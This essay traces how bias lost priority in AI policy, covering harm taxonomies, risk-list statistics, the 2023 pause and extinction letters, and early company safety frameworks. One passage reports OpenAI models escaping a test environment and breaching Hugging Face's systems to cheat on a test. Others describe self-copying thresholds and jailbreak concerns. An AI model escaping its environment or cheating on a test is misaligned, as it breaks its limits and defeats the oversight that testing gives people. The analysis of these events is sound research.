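They gave several reasons why this is hard to answer. Many groups should have a say in setting a threshold, people disagree about what counts as unacceptably toxic speech, and a threshold fixed today may enforce values that society later abandons. These are reasons of principle, and they match Swierstra's second test, agreement about what is bad. Two years before the first company frameworks, people who took bias seriously already had trouble saying what score should count as a failure. But the team called for more research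 on such thresholds rather than concluding that bias should go without one.

### Allocative and representational harm

Fairness researchers divide the harms of bias into two main kinds. Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and two colleagues introduced the distinction to machine learning in 2017. An allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly withholds an opportunity or resource, such as a job, a loan or medical care. A representational harm occurs when a system portrays a social group in a way that demeans, stereotypes or erases it.

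Amazon's automated recruitment experiment is an example of an allocative harm that a company caught in time. Its program learned from past hiring decisions how to score job applicants, and it marked down CVs containing the word "women", as in "women's chess club". Amazon corrected for the word, but the program still favored men because the company had hired too few women for it to learn anything else. Amazon gave up on the project.

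A standard example of representational harm comes from a 2013 study by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney. She found that searches for first names common among Black Americans brought up more advertisements containing the word "arrest" than searches for names common among white Americans. The advertisements linked Black people with crime, whether or not anyone lost a job or a loan as a result.

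Allocative harms are harder in Swierstra's sense. An auditor can count rejected applicants and compare groups, and most people agree it is wrong to reject someone for being a woman. It is much less clear how to count the damage done by an insulting advertisement. A policy that treats "bias" as a single soft harm therefore groups a measurable loss with one that is much more difficult to measure.

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) includes both kinds in a broader scheme that divides sociotechnical harms into five categories. Sociotechnical harms come from a system together with the society that uses it.

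| Kind of harm | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system demeans, stereotypes or erases a group | An image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns mostly Black women |
| Allocative | A system unfairly withholds resources or opportunities | Advertisers use race to decide who sees housing advertisements |
| Quality of service | A system works worse for some groups | Speech recognition gets 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers |
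| Interpersonal | A system damages relations between people, or a person's privacy, health or control over their life | A man uses an app to interfere with his former partner's car |
| Societal | A system damages institutions, culture, the economy or the environment | Bots create the illusion that many people hold an opinion |

Eight of the eleven authors worked at Google, so the departures of Gebru and Mitchell had not ended this kind of research there. To build the scheme, they reviewed 172 articles and other documents and grouped the harms they found. Their search terms included "allocative harm" and "representational harm" but nothing about catastrophe or loss of control. This partly explains why those two harms are prominent in the scheme and extinction is absent.

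Shelby and colleagues wrote that the order of their categories was not a ranking, and warned that any taxonomy can steer attention toward some issues and away from others. Most taxonomies don't rank harms either. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) write in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that taxonomies usually sort harms by subject, by who or what caused them, and by who suffers them. They define risk as typically also involving likelihood and severity. By that definition, the DeepMind and Google lists cover harms, and someone would still have to assess how likely and severe each one is to work out the risks.

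### What 74 frameworks list

Two lists might be unusual, so looking at many is a better test of whether taxonomies neglect soft harms. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) started a public database of published risk lists in *The AI Risk Repository* and have kept expanding it. By March 2026 it held 1,725 risks from 74 documents, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains. They could classify the risks in 72 of the documents.

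| Topic | Share of the 72 documents that include it |
|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | about 61% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 49% |
| Misinformation | 47% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 26% |

The misinformation row in this table covers a whole domain with two subdomains, so documents qualify for it more easily than for the other rows, which each cover one subdomain. The whole domain of discrimination and toxic content appears in 69% of the documents. On these figures, published lists don't neglect bias. They include unfair discrimination about as often as weapons and cyberattacks, and more often than loss of control, though they include misinformation less often.

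The lists also mix the two fields' concerns more than research papers do. Of the 35 documents that include AI pursuing its own goals, about 20 also include unfair discrimination, about the same share as in the whole collection. This is partly because Slattery and colleagues looked for broad classifications and excluded any that dealt with a single category of risk. A paper only about unfair decisions or only about bioweapons would not have qualified.

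How often a harm appears in these lists is weak evidence of its priority. A one-line mention counts as much as a whole chapter. Authors also borrow from one another, and the repository's own seven domains are adapted from DeepMind's six areas. DeepMind's 2021 report had more than 1,100 citations by November 2025, the most of any document in the collection, so a harm may recur partly because that report included it. Above all, the repository does not record how likely or severe each harm is. Slattery and colleagues called for such estimates, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* later gathered them from 272 experts.

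Averages across the collection also hide large differences between documents. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which Toby Shevlane of DeepMind and colleagues published in 2023, covers only two of the 24 subdomains: weapons and cyberattacks, and dangerous capabilities. DeepMind's 2021 report covers 13, including discrimination, but neither dangerous capabilities nor AI pursuing its own goals. The two lists, published within two years by researchers at one company, have very little in common, partly because a paper about extreme risks will by definition leave out most cases of bias. Even so, the content of a company's safety framework could depend heavily on which of its researchers' lists it started from.

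The repository also helps in judging Swierstra's third test, whether the technology causes the harm directly. Slattery and colleagues recorded whether the cause given in each entry was a human or an AI system. For unfair discrimination, the given cause was an AI system in 71% of entries and a human in 13%. For cyberattacks and weapons, it was a human in 76%. These figures only reflect how authors describe harms, but if directness were the criterion, most of the descriptions would favor putting bias above weapons.

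### Listed harms and recorded incidents

In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared the risks researchers list, the risks developers worry about, and the harms that actually happen, which might all differ. For the developers' view, they collected about 460,000 model cards (the short descriptions that developers publish with their models) from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

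Only 14% of the cards had a section related to risk, and 96% of those sections were exact copies of others. Many developers had left the website's template unfilled. After removing the copies, the researchers had 2,672 cards and used a language model to extract the risks from them. Merging duplicates left 2,863 distinct risks. The researchers compared these with the 967 risks then in the MIT repository and with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm from AI.

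Developers wrote mostly about technical problems, including bias, safety and the limits of their models. The risks in the MIT repository more often concerned governance, effects on society and the loss of human control over decisions, three categories that together accounted for fewer than 15% of the recorded incidents. Neither source covered fraud and manipulation much, although they were common in the incidents. Rao and colleagues suggest that such harms are hard to foresee because they depend on what users decide to do.

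The exact shares are less certain. Rao and colleagues write that the developers' technical categories account for over half of recorded harms, but also that malicious use and misinformation make up the largest share of incidents. Both seem possible only if some incidents count in more than one category. Most of the developers are also not the companies that write safety frameworks, since anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face.

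The incident record probably undercounts allocative harm, because news reports will cover a celebrity deepfake but are likely to miss an applicant rejected by a hiring program. It also can't include a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. A company could therefore accept every figure in the catalog and still reasonably put pandemics first because of the possible death toll. The company would have a harder time explaining why fraud, which is common and measurable, should get no threshold.

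The lists did not give bias a low priority. Researchers at Google and DeepMind had named and defined it and collected evidence of it, and lists by other authors included it about as often as weapons. But the lists left open how severe each harm was and what a developer should do about it. If bias lost priority in AI policy, it must have happened later, when companies and governments decided which harms would have thresholds and be grounds for stopping a release.

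## The dispute over present harms and extinction, from 2023

Companies began to set those thresholds in 2023, while researchers were arguing in open letters and newspapers about which AI harms deserved attention. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. Over the next eleven weeks, thousands of people signed warnings about the systems that might follow, and leading fairness researchers called such warnings a distraction from harms AI was already causing. If those researchers were right, talk of extinction helps explain how bias lost priority.

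### Two open letters

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on March 22, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to step in if the labs would not. More than 27,000 people had signed it by early May, including Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning.

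The signatories wrote about other harms as well as extinction. They asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda and automate fulfilling jobs, and whether to build minds that might replace humans. They wanted watermarks on synthetic media, an auditing system and legal liability for harm. The letter's first footnote cites *Stochastic Parrots* and DeepMind's list of 21 risks alongside Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and Zac Kenton, who had worked on that list, signed the letter.

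Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell rejected this use of their paper. In a reply on March 31, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but complained of "fearmongering and AI hype", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They thought that phrases like "powerful digital minds" made readers imagine a being behind the text and blame it for harms that were its builders' responsibility. The summary of *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* on the website of DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, attributes the harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and calls for regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices.

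In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters and that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". The Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

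Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan objected that the signatories proposed nothing to reduce the harms of existing AI. Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023) lists their examples, which include careless misinformation, unpaid use of artists' work and leaks of personal data. The objection applies to the pause, which would have left every released system in use. It is less fair to the rest of the letter, because the proposals on liability and watermarking also apply to today's systems.

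The Future of Life Institute answered its critics in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The institute called discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers deeply concerning, pointed out that it had supported the EU's AI Act, and described present and future harms as "not mutually exclusive challenges".

Some signatories agreed with the critics more than the dispute suggested. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, who had studied at MIT, questioned 37 of the experts who signed and summarized the answers in Communications of the ACM. Many did not expect a pause, and many were not mainly worried about extinction. They talked about misinformation, lost jobs, people's attachment to chatbots and the power of large technology companies. Thirty-seven experts can't represent everyone who signed, but their answers show that signing did not reliably indicate whether someone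 was more concerned about extinction or present harms.

On May 30, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a much narrower text, a single sentence calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signers. They included the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei). None of the three is on the pause letter's list of prominent signatories.

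The sentence mentions no present harm and recommends no particular action. Dan Hendrycks, who directed the center, said in the press release that governments and companies should also deal with misinformation and malicious use, but this did not satisfy critics. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) argued that a danger can affect a whole society without threatening its existence, as social media has, and criticized the signers for ignoring such dangers. Bender wrote on Twitter that people should worry about the harms companies were actually doing, not about Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

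Hendrycks told The New York Times (*AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*) that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who until then had voiced such concerns only in private. If so, these leaders already had their priorities before the public campaign. Amodei, for example, had been writing about the safety of advanced AI since 2016. The leaders' beliefs may therefore have shaped company policy even if the public debate of 2023 changed nothing.

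### The critics' case

The critics began with the evidence. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of wages. Researchers had documented these harms, while the reports raising fears of extinction came largely from companies that would not let outsiders examine their data. Hanna and Bender thought the focus on extinction suited the companies. In the summer of 2023, AI executives made voluntary commitments at the White House, which the two called "toothless". The commitments hinted at an apocalypse instead of emphasizing harms people were already suffering.

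Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues explained in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* how one worry might displace another. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, researchers have limited time, and people take cues from one another about what to worry about, so calling extinction a global priority means giving something else lower priority. The four did not want research on extinction to stop, but they thought it should have lower priority than AI's effects on workers and privacy, and its biased decisions.

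They also argued that the two aims can require opposite rules. A government that fears an uncontrollable AI may stop companies from releasing their models openly. That could make AI systems less transparent and protect monopolies, both of which worry people who study present harms.

They raised the fanaticism objection by comparing the argument from stakes to Pascal's wager, which holds that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. The four pointed out that people don't live this way and spend little on deflecting asteroids, although an impact could wipe us out. They thought we could wait because an AI would need people until machines ran the mines, power plants and chip factories. Each step toward such an economy would be a "checkpoint", where people could see the danger growing and intervene.

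The claim about corporate interest is less convincing than the claim about limited attention, because companies disagreed. Meta's leaders did not sign the extinction statement, and Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, dismissed speculative predictions and said that current problems deserved full attention. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the checkpoint argument, is a vice president at Google. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues add in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) that industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down their dangers, and that a company that exaggerates them invites regulation. A company might still prefer rules that apply only to future systems, since those cost it nothing today.

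### The case against waiting

Huw Price, a philosopher who had signed the pause letter, thought the critics had put the burden of proof on the wrong side. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) responds to a June 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about AI doomsday. Price appealed to the ordinary risk-management rule that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow this rule when they examine many people who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack is so dangerous.

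Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price wants a much stricter standard when 8 billion lives are at stake, and suggests commercial aviation as a rough guide. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is around 1 in 10 million per flight.

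On this reasoning, anyone who wants to set extinction aside has to show that it is almost impossible. It isn't enough for a well-qualified skeptic to find it unlikely. The two sides also can't settle the disagreement in the usual way, by waiting to see what happens, because humanity would probably get only one chance to respond correctly to a dangerous superintelligence, as Swoboda and colleagues note.

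They also doubt the later checkpoints. People can decide not to build a superintelligent machine, but once it exists it could persuade or trick them into giving it resources, so its dependence on them might not protect them for long. Even if clear warnings come, governments need time to prepare. An essay in TIME argues that even if AI smarter than people is 20 years away, that is a short time to build global institutions. The essay compares AI to climate change, where governments have to both deal with today's air pollution and prevent worse weather later.

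Price's rule sets a threshold for taking a risk seriously but doesn't determine how high to rank it. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, and many existing dangers are worse. It is also unclear whether one "flight" for AI should be a new model, a year of progress, or the whole future of the technology. Putting extinction first requires a probability far above Price's threshold. Price replies that experts' estimates are far from tiny, but leading experts disagree enormously about the probability.

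### Attempts to end the opposition

Others thought the two sides disagreed less than they supposed. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe the two camps, which they label "Ethics" and "Alignment", as stereotypes. Both groups believe technology companies rarely take responsibility seriously enough, want stronger regulation and often the same policies, and fear that design flaws will be harder to correct later.

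Bristow and colleagues also identify disagreements that a more civil debate would not resolve. People in the Alignment camp generally expect that it will eventually be possible to build AI that nobody can control, while people in the Ethics camp think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Someone who thinks such AI is close to impossible will see almost any money spent on preventing it as wasted. The camps also differ over whether to protect the greatest number of people or to help the worst off first.

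Some writers have tried to show that present harms matter even by the standards of people who care most about extinction. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), which the pause letter cites, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that social and political damage from existing AI could make other existential risks worse. They describe possible mechanisms but don't estimate probabilities, so a developer can't use their argument to work out how much a less biased model would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

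A few people bridged the divide. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* describes a 2023 statement against AI harms whose signers included both Gebru and researchers at Google DeepMind. Alondra Nelson, who had recently left the Biden administration, shared the statement and cited a working group that considered both present harms and uncertain future ones urgent. It is easier to call both urgent in a statement than to fund both from a limited budget.

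### Public concern

The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms combines at least three claims: that such talk makes the public care less about those harms, that it leads journalists and politicians to neglect them, and that it draws money away from addressing them. Each could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the first claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants, recruited through the survey company Prolific, were 3,000 Americans in the first experiment, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits,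 and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across topics.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. As intended, the extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

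| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | not measured | not measured | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

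Six of the seven estimates are positive. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and they corrected for the chance that a few of so many tests would look significant by luck. After the correction, only the rise of 0.18 is statistically significant. The fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, the one result that favors the distraction claim, narrowly misses the usual cutoff of 0.05 (its corrected p-value is 0.051), and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they read.

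This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop worrying about bias or misinformation, but it can't show what years of such headlines do. Participants could also rate every harm highly, whereas Richards and colleagues were concerned with scarce things such as laws, research time and money. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank harms, which forces a choice, but their main results come from the separate ratings.

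People who worry about extinction sometimes overstated this result. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful. A University of Zurich summary quotes her as saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise treats the experiments as evidence about individuals that leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulation.

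Messages about extinction may also be a poor way to hold the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaign organizations, argue that such messages have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths. They report that people are more concerned by messages about jobs, relationships or mental health. Those are soft harms, but the examples do not include unfair treatment of minorities, so public pressure might raise the priority of some soft harms without raising the priority of bias.

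### Media and policy attention

Swoboda and colleagues examined the second claim by breaking the distraction argument into four supposed effects of extinction talk. Such talk was said to increase investment in AI, help executives dominate policy debates, let companies steer discussion toward the future, and lead politicians to legislate for future systems. For each effect, they asked whether it had happened, whether extinction talk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. They found most of these links unsupported. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear of extinction.

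California offers some evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts lawmakers from present harms. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. If the claim were true, the opposite should have happened. But one state is a small sample, and the critics who make the claim reasonably object that it is being treated as false until somebody proves causation. Risto Uuk, who disputes the claim, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful AI systems.

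Swoboda and colleagues cite broader evidence that Grunewald, who works on AI governance, collected in 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and members of Congress had introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. Prominent critics of AI companies gained followers on Twitter faster during the months of extinction headlines than before. However, a British summit in November devoted three of its four roundtables on risks to extreme ones.

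Grunewald also used Google search data from January 2022 onward to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other subjects. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), searches for Buolamwini's organization, the Algorithmic Justice League, rose by an estimated 0.3 standard deviations and searches for Emily Bender by 0.4. Searches for algorithmic bias rose by an estimated 0.2, but this was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Searches for copyright fell by an estimated 0.3 and for "AI ethics" by 0.1, although interest in both grew over the whole period.

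These estimates depend on the assumption that nothing except general interest in AI drove both kinds of search, which Grunewald accepted was not really true. Searches for Bender may also have risen because of the dispute itself, since reporters who wrote about extinction wanted an opponent to quote. A reader who looks up Bender after such an article has not necessarily learned anything about discrimination.

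Growth in attention can also hide a loss of priority. If a newspaper goes from 100 articles a year about AI to 300, while its articles about bias go from 30 to 45, coverage of bias grows by half but its share falls from 30% to 15%. Counts of followers and searches don't show such a change unless someone compares them with the total. The 2026 review contrasts the survey experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. A shrinking share of attention is one way this could happen.

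### Money

There is even less evidence on funding. The Ford Foundation, a major funder of AI ethics groups, gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023, an increase from about $114,000 to $443,000 a year. Its support for Gebru's institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms, without giving a timetable.

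So extinction talk did not cause an immediate collapse in funding. But foundations can take months to decide on a grant, and August 2023 was only three months after the extinction statement. Ford had also chosen these causes long before, and would be among the last donors to abandon them. A better test would be to follow donors with no prior commitment and compare what each field received over several years. Grunewald's figures end in 2023, so they would not show any slower change.

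Figures on grants to nonprofits also don't show which problems people choose to work on. The Ford Foundation's accounts, for example, don't record a graduate who joins a laboratory to work on loss of control but might otherwise have studied discrimination. Bristow and colleagues report that critics complain the Alignment camp has been better at recruiting students and at getting sympathizers into influential positions.

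### Priorities inside companies

Surveys showing that the public still worries about bias are weak evidence that companies do, because a company could move its whole testing team from discrimination to bioweapons without changing public opinion about either. To test the distraction claim inside the companies that write the frameworks, a researcher would need to know how many staff worked on each harm before and after 2023, how much computing power they had, and how often their findings delayed a launch.

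Only fragments of evidence are public. Google had dismissed the leaders of its fairness team by early 2021, so the extinction debate of 2023 can't have caused those dismissals. In February 2024 Google took Gemini's image generator offline because it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, which chief executive Sundar Pichai called "unacceptable". Swoboda and colleagues treat the episode as evidence that companies still care about immediate harms, at least those that damage their brands. It also shows that a company can halt a product over a soft harm when it wants to. But Google acted after the pictures had embarrassed it, whereas a capability threshold is supposed to trigger action before release, without a public outcry.

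### The argument in 2026

The dispute revived in September 2026, after two weeks of new warnings about advanced AI from leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Who Is AI Risk For?* (2026), Jenny Domino, a doctoral candidate at Harvard Law School, and Jen Weedon, who teaches at Columbia University, complained that imagined catastrophes had "dominated the mainstream discourse" and asked what AI was doing to people and their rights in the meantime.

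They mainly criticize the habit of treating risk as a property of a model. They argue that people choose which risks to name and measure, and that when a company describes dangers as part of its model, managing them becomes the job of the company and its technical experts. Less attention then goes to who is accountable and what an injured person can do about it. They count OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks among the documents that spread this view of risk beyond the companies.

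Domino and Weedon give two examples from that summer. In June, the American government issued an export control order that led Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. Officials cited a possible "jailbreak", a way around the models' safeguards that could have helped hackers. Anthropic disputed this, and the government later lifted the restrictions. According to Domino and Weedon, people paid more attention to the models' abilities than to the government's failure to give a clear process or standard of evidence.

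A few weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to get data that would help them cheat on a test. News organizations wrote about a "rogue" agent and "out-of-control AI". But independent investigators described several human decisions that contributed to the breach, and OpenAI acknowledged that one of its teams had noticed an agent from the experiment using the internet in May.

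The breach weakens one of the critics' arguments from 2023. Hanna and Bender had called machines going rogue a "fantasy" and denied that language models could reason. By 2026, AI agents had planned and carried out a real intrusion into another company. The intrusion was far less serious than extinction, but it is the sort of warning that Richards and colleagues expected people to see at a checkpoint. The breach weakens Domino and Weedon's argument less because that argument doesn't require the danger to be imaginary. If OpenAI's staff saw a warning in May and the breach still happened, the company's management was part of the problem, and a test of the model's abilities would not have revealed that.

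The essay adds little evidence that catastrophic risks distract from present harms. Domino and Weedon don't measure how much attention present harms lost, and both of their examples are about security, so neither shows coverage of catastrophe replacing coverage of bias. They have a better explanation for why bias rarely gets a threshold. A developer can test a model's hacking skills before releasing it, but whether an employer will use that model to reject applicants unfairly depends partly on decisions the employer hasn't made yet.

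## The first company safety frameworks choose their risks, 2023 and 2024

Between September 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a first safety framework. All three set conditions for holding back a model that became too dangerous, but none set one for bias. The frameworks share a basic design that suits some harms much better than others, which may partly explain the omission.

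### How an if-then commitment works

The design rests on if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, its developer must have certain safeguards in place, and will delay the model if they aren't ready. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) was an early statement of the idea. It came from METR, then called ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Holden Karnofsky, who had led Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, helped METR develop the idea and later explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), using chemical and biological weapons as his example.

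A developer starts with a threat model, such as a terrorist using AI to make a dangerous pathogen. Karnofsky cites an estimate, given to Congress, that about 30,000 people could assemble an influenza virus from its published genome. Few people with such skills want to kill anyone. But a terrorist without the training might succeed with an expert on call, and a capable enough model could provide similar help to anyone with access to it.

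The developer then sets a capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a "tripwire". He imagines a user with a college education but no deep expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months. A model crosses the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

Nobody can directly test whether a model helps people carry out a biological attack, because volunteers would have to make and release a real weapon. Testers could instead give volunteers similar laboratory work with a harmless microbe, and let one group use the model while another has only search engines and textbooks. The difference between the groups' results indicates the marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools make possible. More often, testers ask the model questions about biology. A model that does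 badly is unlikely to be a good adviser, but a high score is much weaker evidence that a model would be a good one, because answering questions is easier than guiding someone through months of laboratory work.

If a model crosses the threshold, its developer must reliably prevent users from getting the dangerous advice. The developer must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, because a thief who had them could undo its training to refuse harmful requests. In Karnofsky's version, a developer that can't do both should not release the model or even store it.

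METR hoped the design would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. The first group could expect the tests to stop development soon, and the second could expect them to change little. But both groups were arguing about catastrophic risk. The compromise offered little to someone worried about biased hiring software, because a promise to act once a danger appears doesn't help with a harm already happening.

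### What the design needs from a harm

Biological weapons suit the design because a developer can describe a path from the model to the harm, measure an ability that comes before the harm, and name a point at which to stop. Karnofsky acknowledges in the Carnegie Endowment primer that harms that build up over many smaller incidents may not fit, because they may be too hard to anticipate. He thinks the best approach may be to notice them and react. He reasoned similarly as a funder in 2016, when he gave lower priority to harms that would develop gradually and leave time to respond. His consistency is some evidence for the principled explanation, and it also shows how a donor's way of choosing causes could end up in company rules.

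Bias in hiring meets several of these requirements. The path to harm is easy to describe. An employer asks a model to rank applicants, and it ranks women below equally qualified men. A developer can test for this before release by giving the model the same CV under different names. But this test measures a tendency, unlike the weapons test, which measures an ability. Developers expect models to become more dangerous in biology as they become more capable, so they can prepare for a threshold before a model reaches it. A more capable model may well be less biased, in which case there is no future threshold to prepare for.

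A developer could choose a stopping point for bias. Since 1978, American regulators have generally treated it as evidence of discrimination if an employer selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group. A developer couldn't apply this rule directly, because the employer decides how many people to hire, but it could adapt the rule to test a model on a standard set of CVs. The threshold would be debatable, as the thresholds for catastrophes are. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) defines catastrophic risks as those that could cause 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in costs, and calls this threshold "somewhat arbitrary".

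A better reason for treating bias differently is that if-then commitments are meant for safeguards that are burdensome or need long preparation, as Karnofsky argued in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). If a fix is quick and easy, a company should apply it as soon as the risk seems at all plausible. On this view, a developer that can reduce bias should do so without waiting for a threshold. This justifies leaving bias out of an if-then commitment, but not releasing a model before anyone has fixed its bias.

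### Anthropic limits its policy to direct catastrophes

Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the biosafety levels American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Anthropic put its own models at level 2, which covered systems that show early signs of dangerous abilities but don't yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

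Anthropic promised to test its models every three months and after each fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better training methods). It set the tests to trigger early and promised to pause training if a model reached the next level before the safeguards were ready.

The policy set a numerical threshold for self-copying. Anthropic listed five sample tasks, including writing a program that spreads to poorly protected computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks would trigger the level 3 response. Anthropic said the tasks were placeholders that would almost certainly change. It was therefore willing to set a provisional number for an ability it had not yet seen in any model.

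Anthropic's policy covered only catastrophic risks, which the company defined as large-scale devastation "directly caused by an AI model", such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In a footnote, the company called "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role" important but outside the document's scope. It described its work against misinformation, bias and toxicity as complementary.

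This definition makes Swierstra's third test, direct causation, a requirement, but Anthropic's main example barely meets it, because a person still has to make and release the weapon. Anthropic presumably meant something looser, such as a single destructive event that would not have happened without the model.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, objected that a catastrophe can also have indirect causes. AI could set off an arms race that leads to conflict, or misinformation campaigns could gradually destroy trust in democratic institutions. Several models that are each below the threshold might also do catastrophic damage together. Kasirzadeh, who had co-written DeepMind's list of 21 risks, suggested simulating such chains of causes, but acknowledged that predicting them long-term would be enormously complex. Her objection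 shows that Anthropic's definition left out some possible catastrophes, but it doesn't give developers a test for them.

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic said that among the risks that met its definition, it had focused on the sources of catastrophe that it thought would arise first and for which it expected to be able to design reasonable tests. This criterion is principled, but it played no part in excluding bias, which the definition had already ruled out.

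### OpenAI includes persuasion

The Preparedness Framework (Beta), which OpenAI (2023) adopted on December 18, covered four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI graded a model's risk in each category from "low" to "critical", before and after applying safeguards. The grade after safeguards determined what the company could do with the model.

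| Grade after safeguards | Persuasion | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (examples) | Permitted action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | As persuasive as a low-quality article | As useful as textbooks and search engines | Release |
| Medium | As persuasive as typical human writing, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source | Helps existing experts create a known threat | Release |
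| High | As persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | Helps someone with basic training create a threat | Further development but no release |
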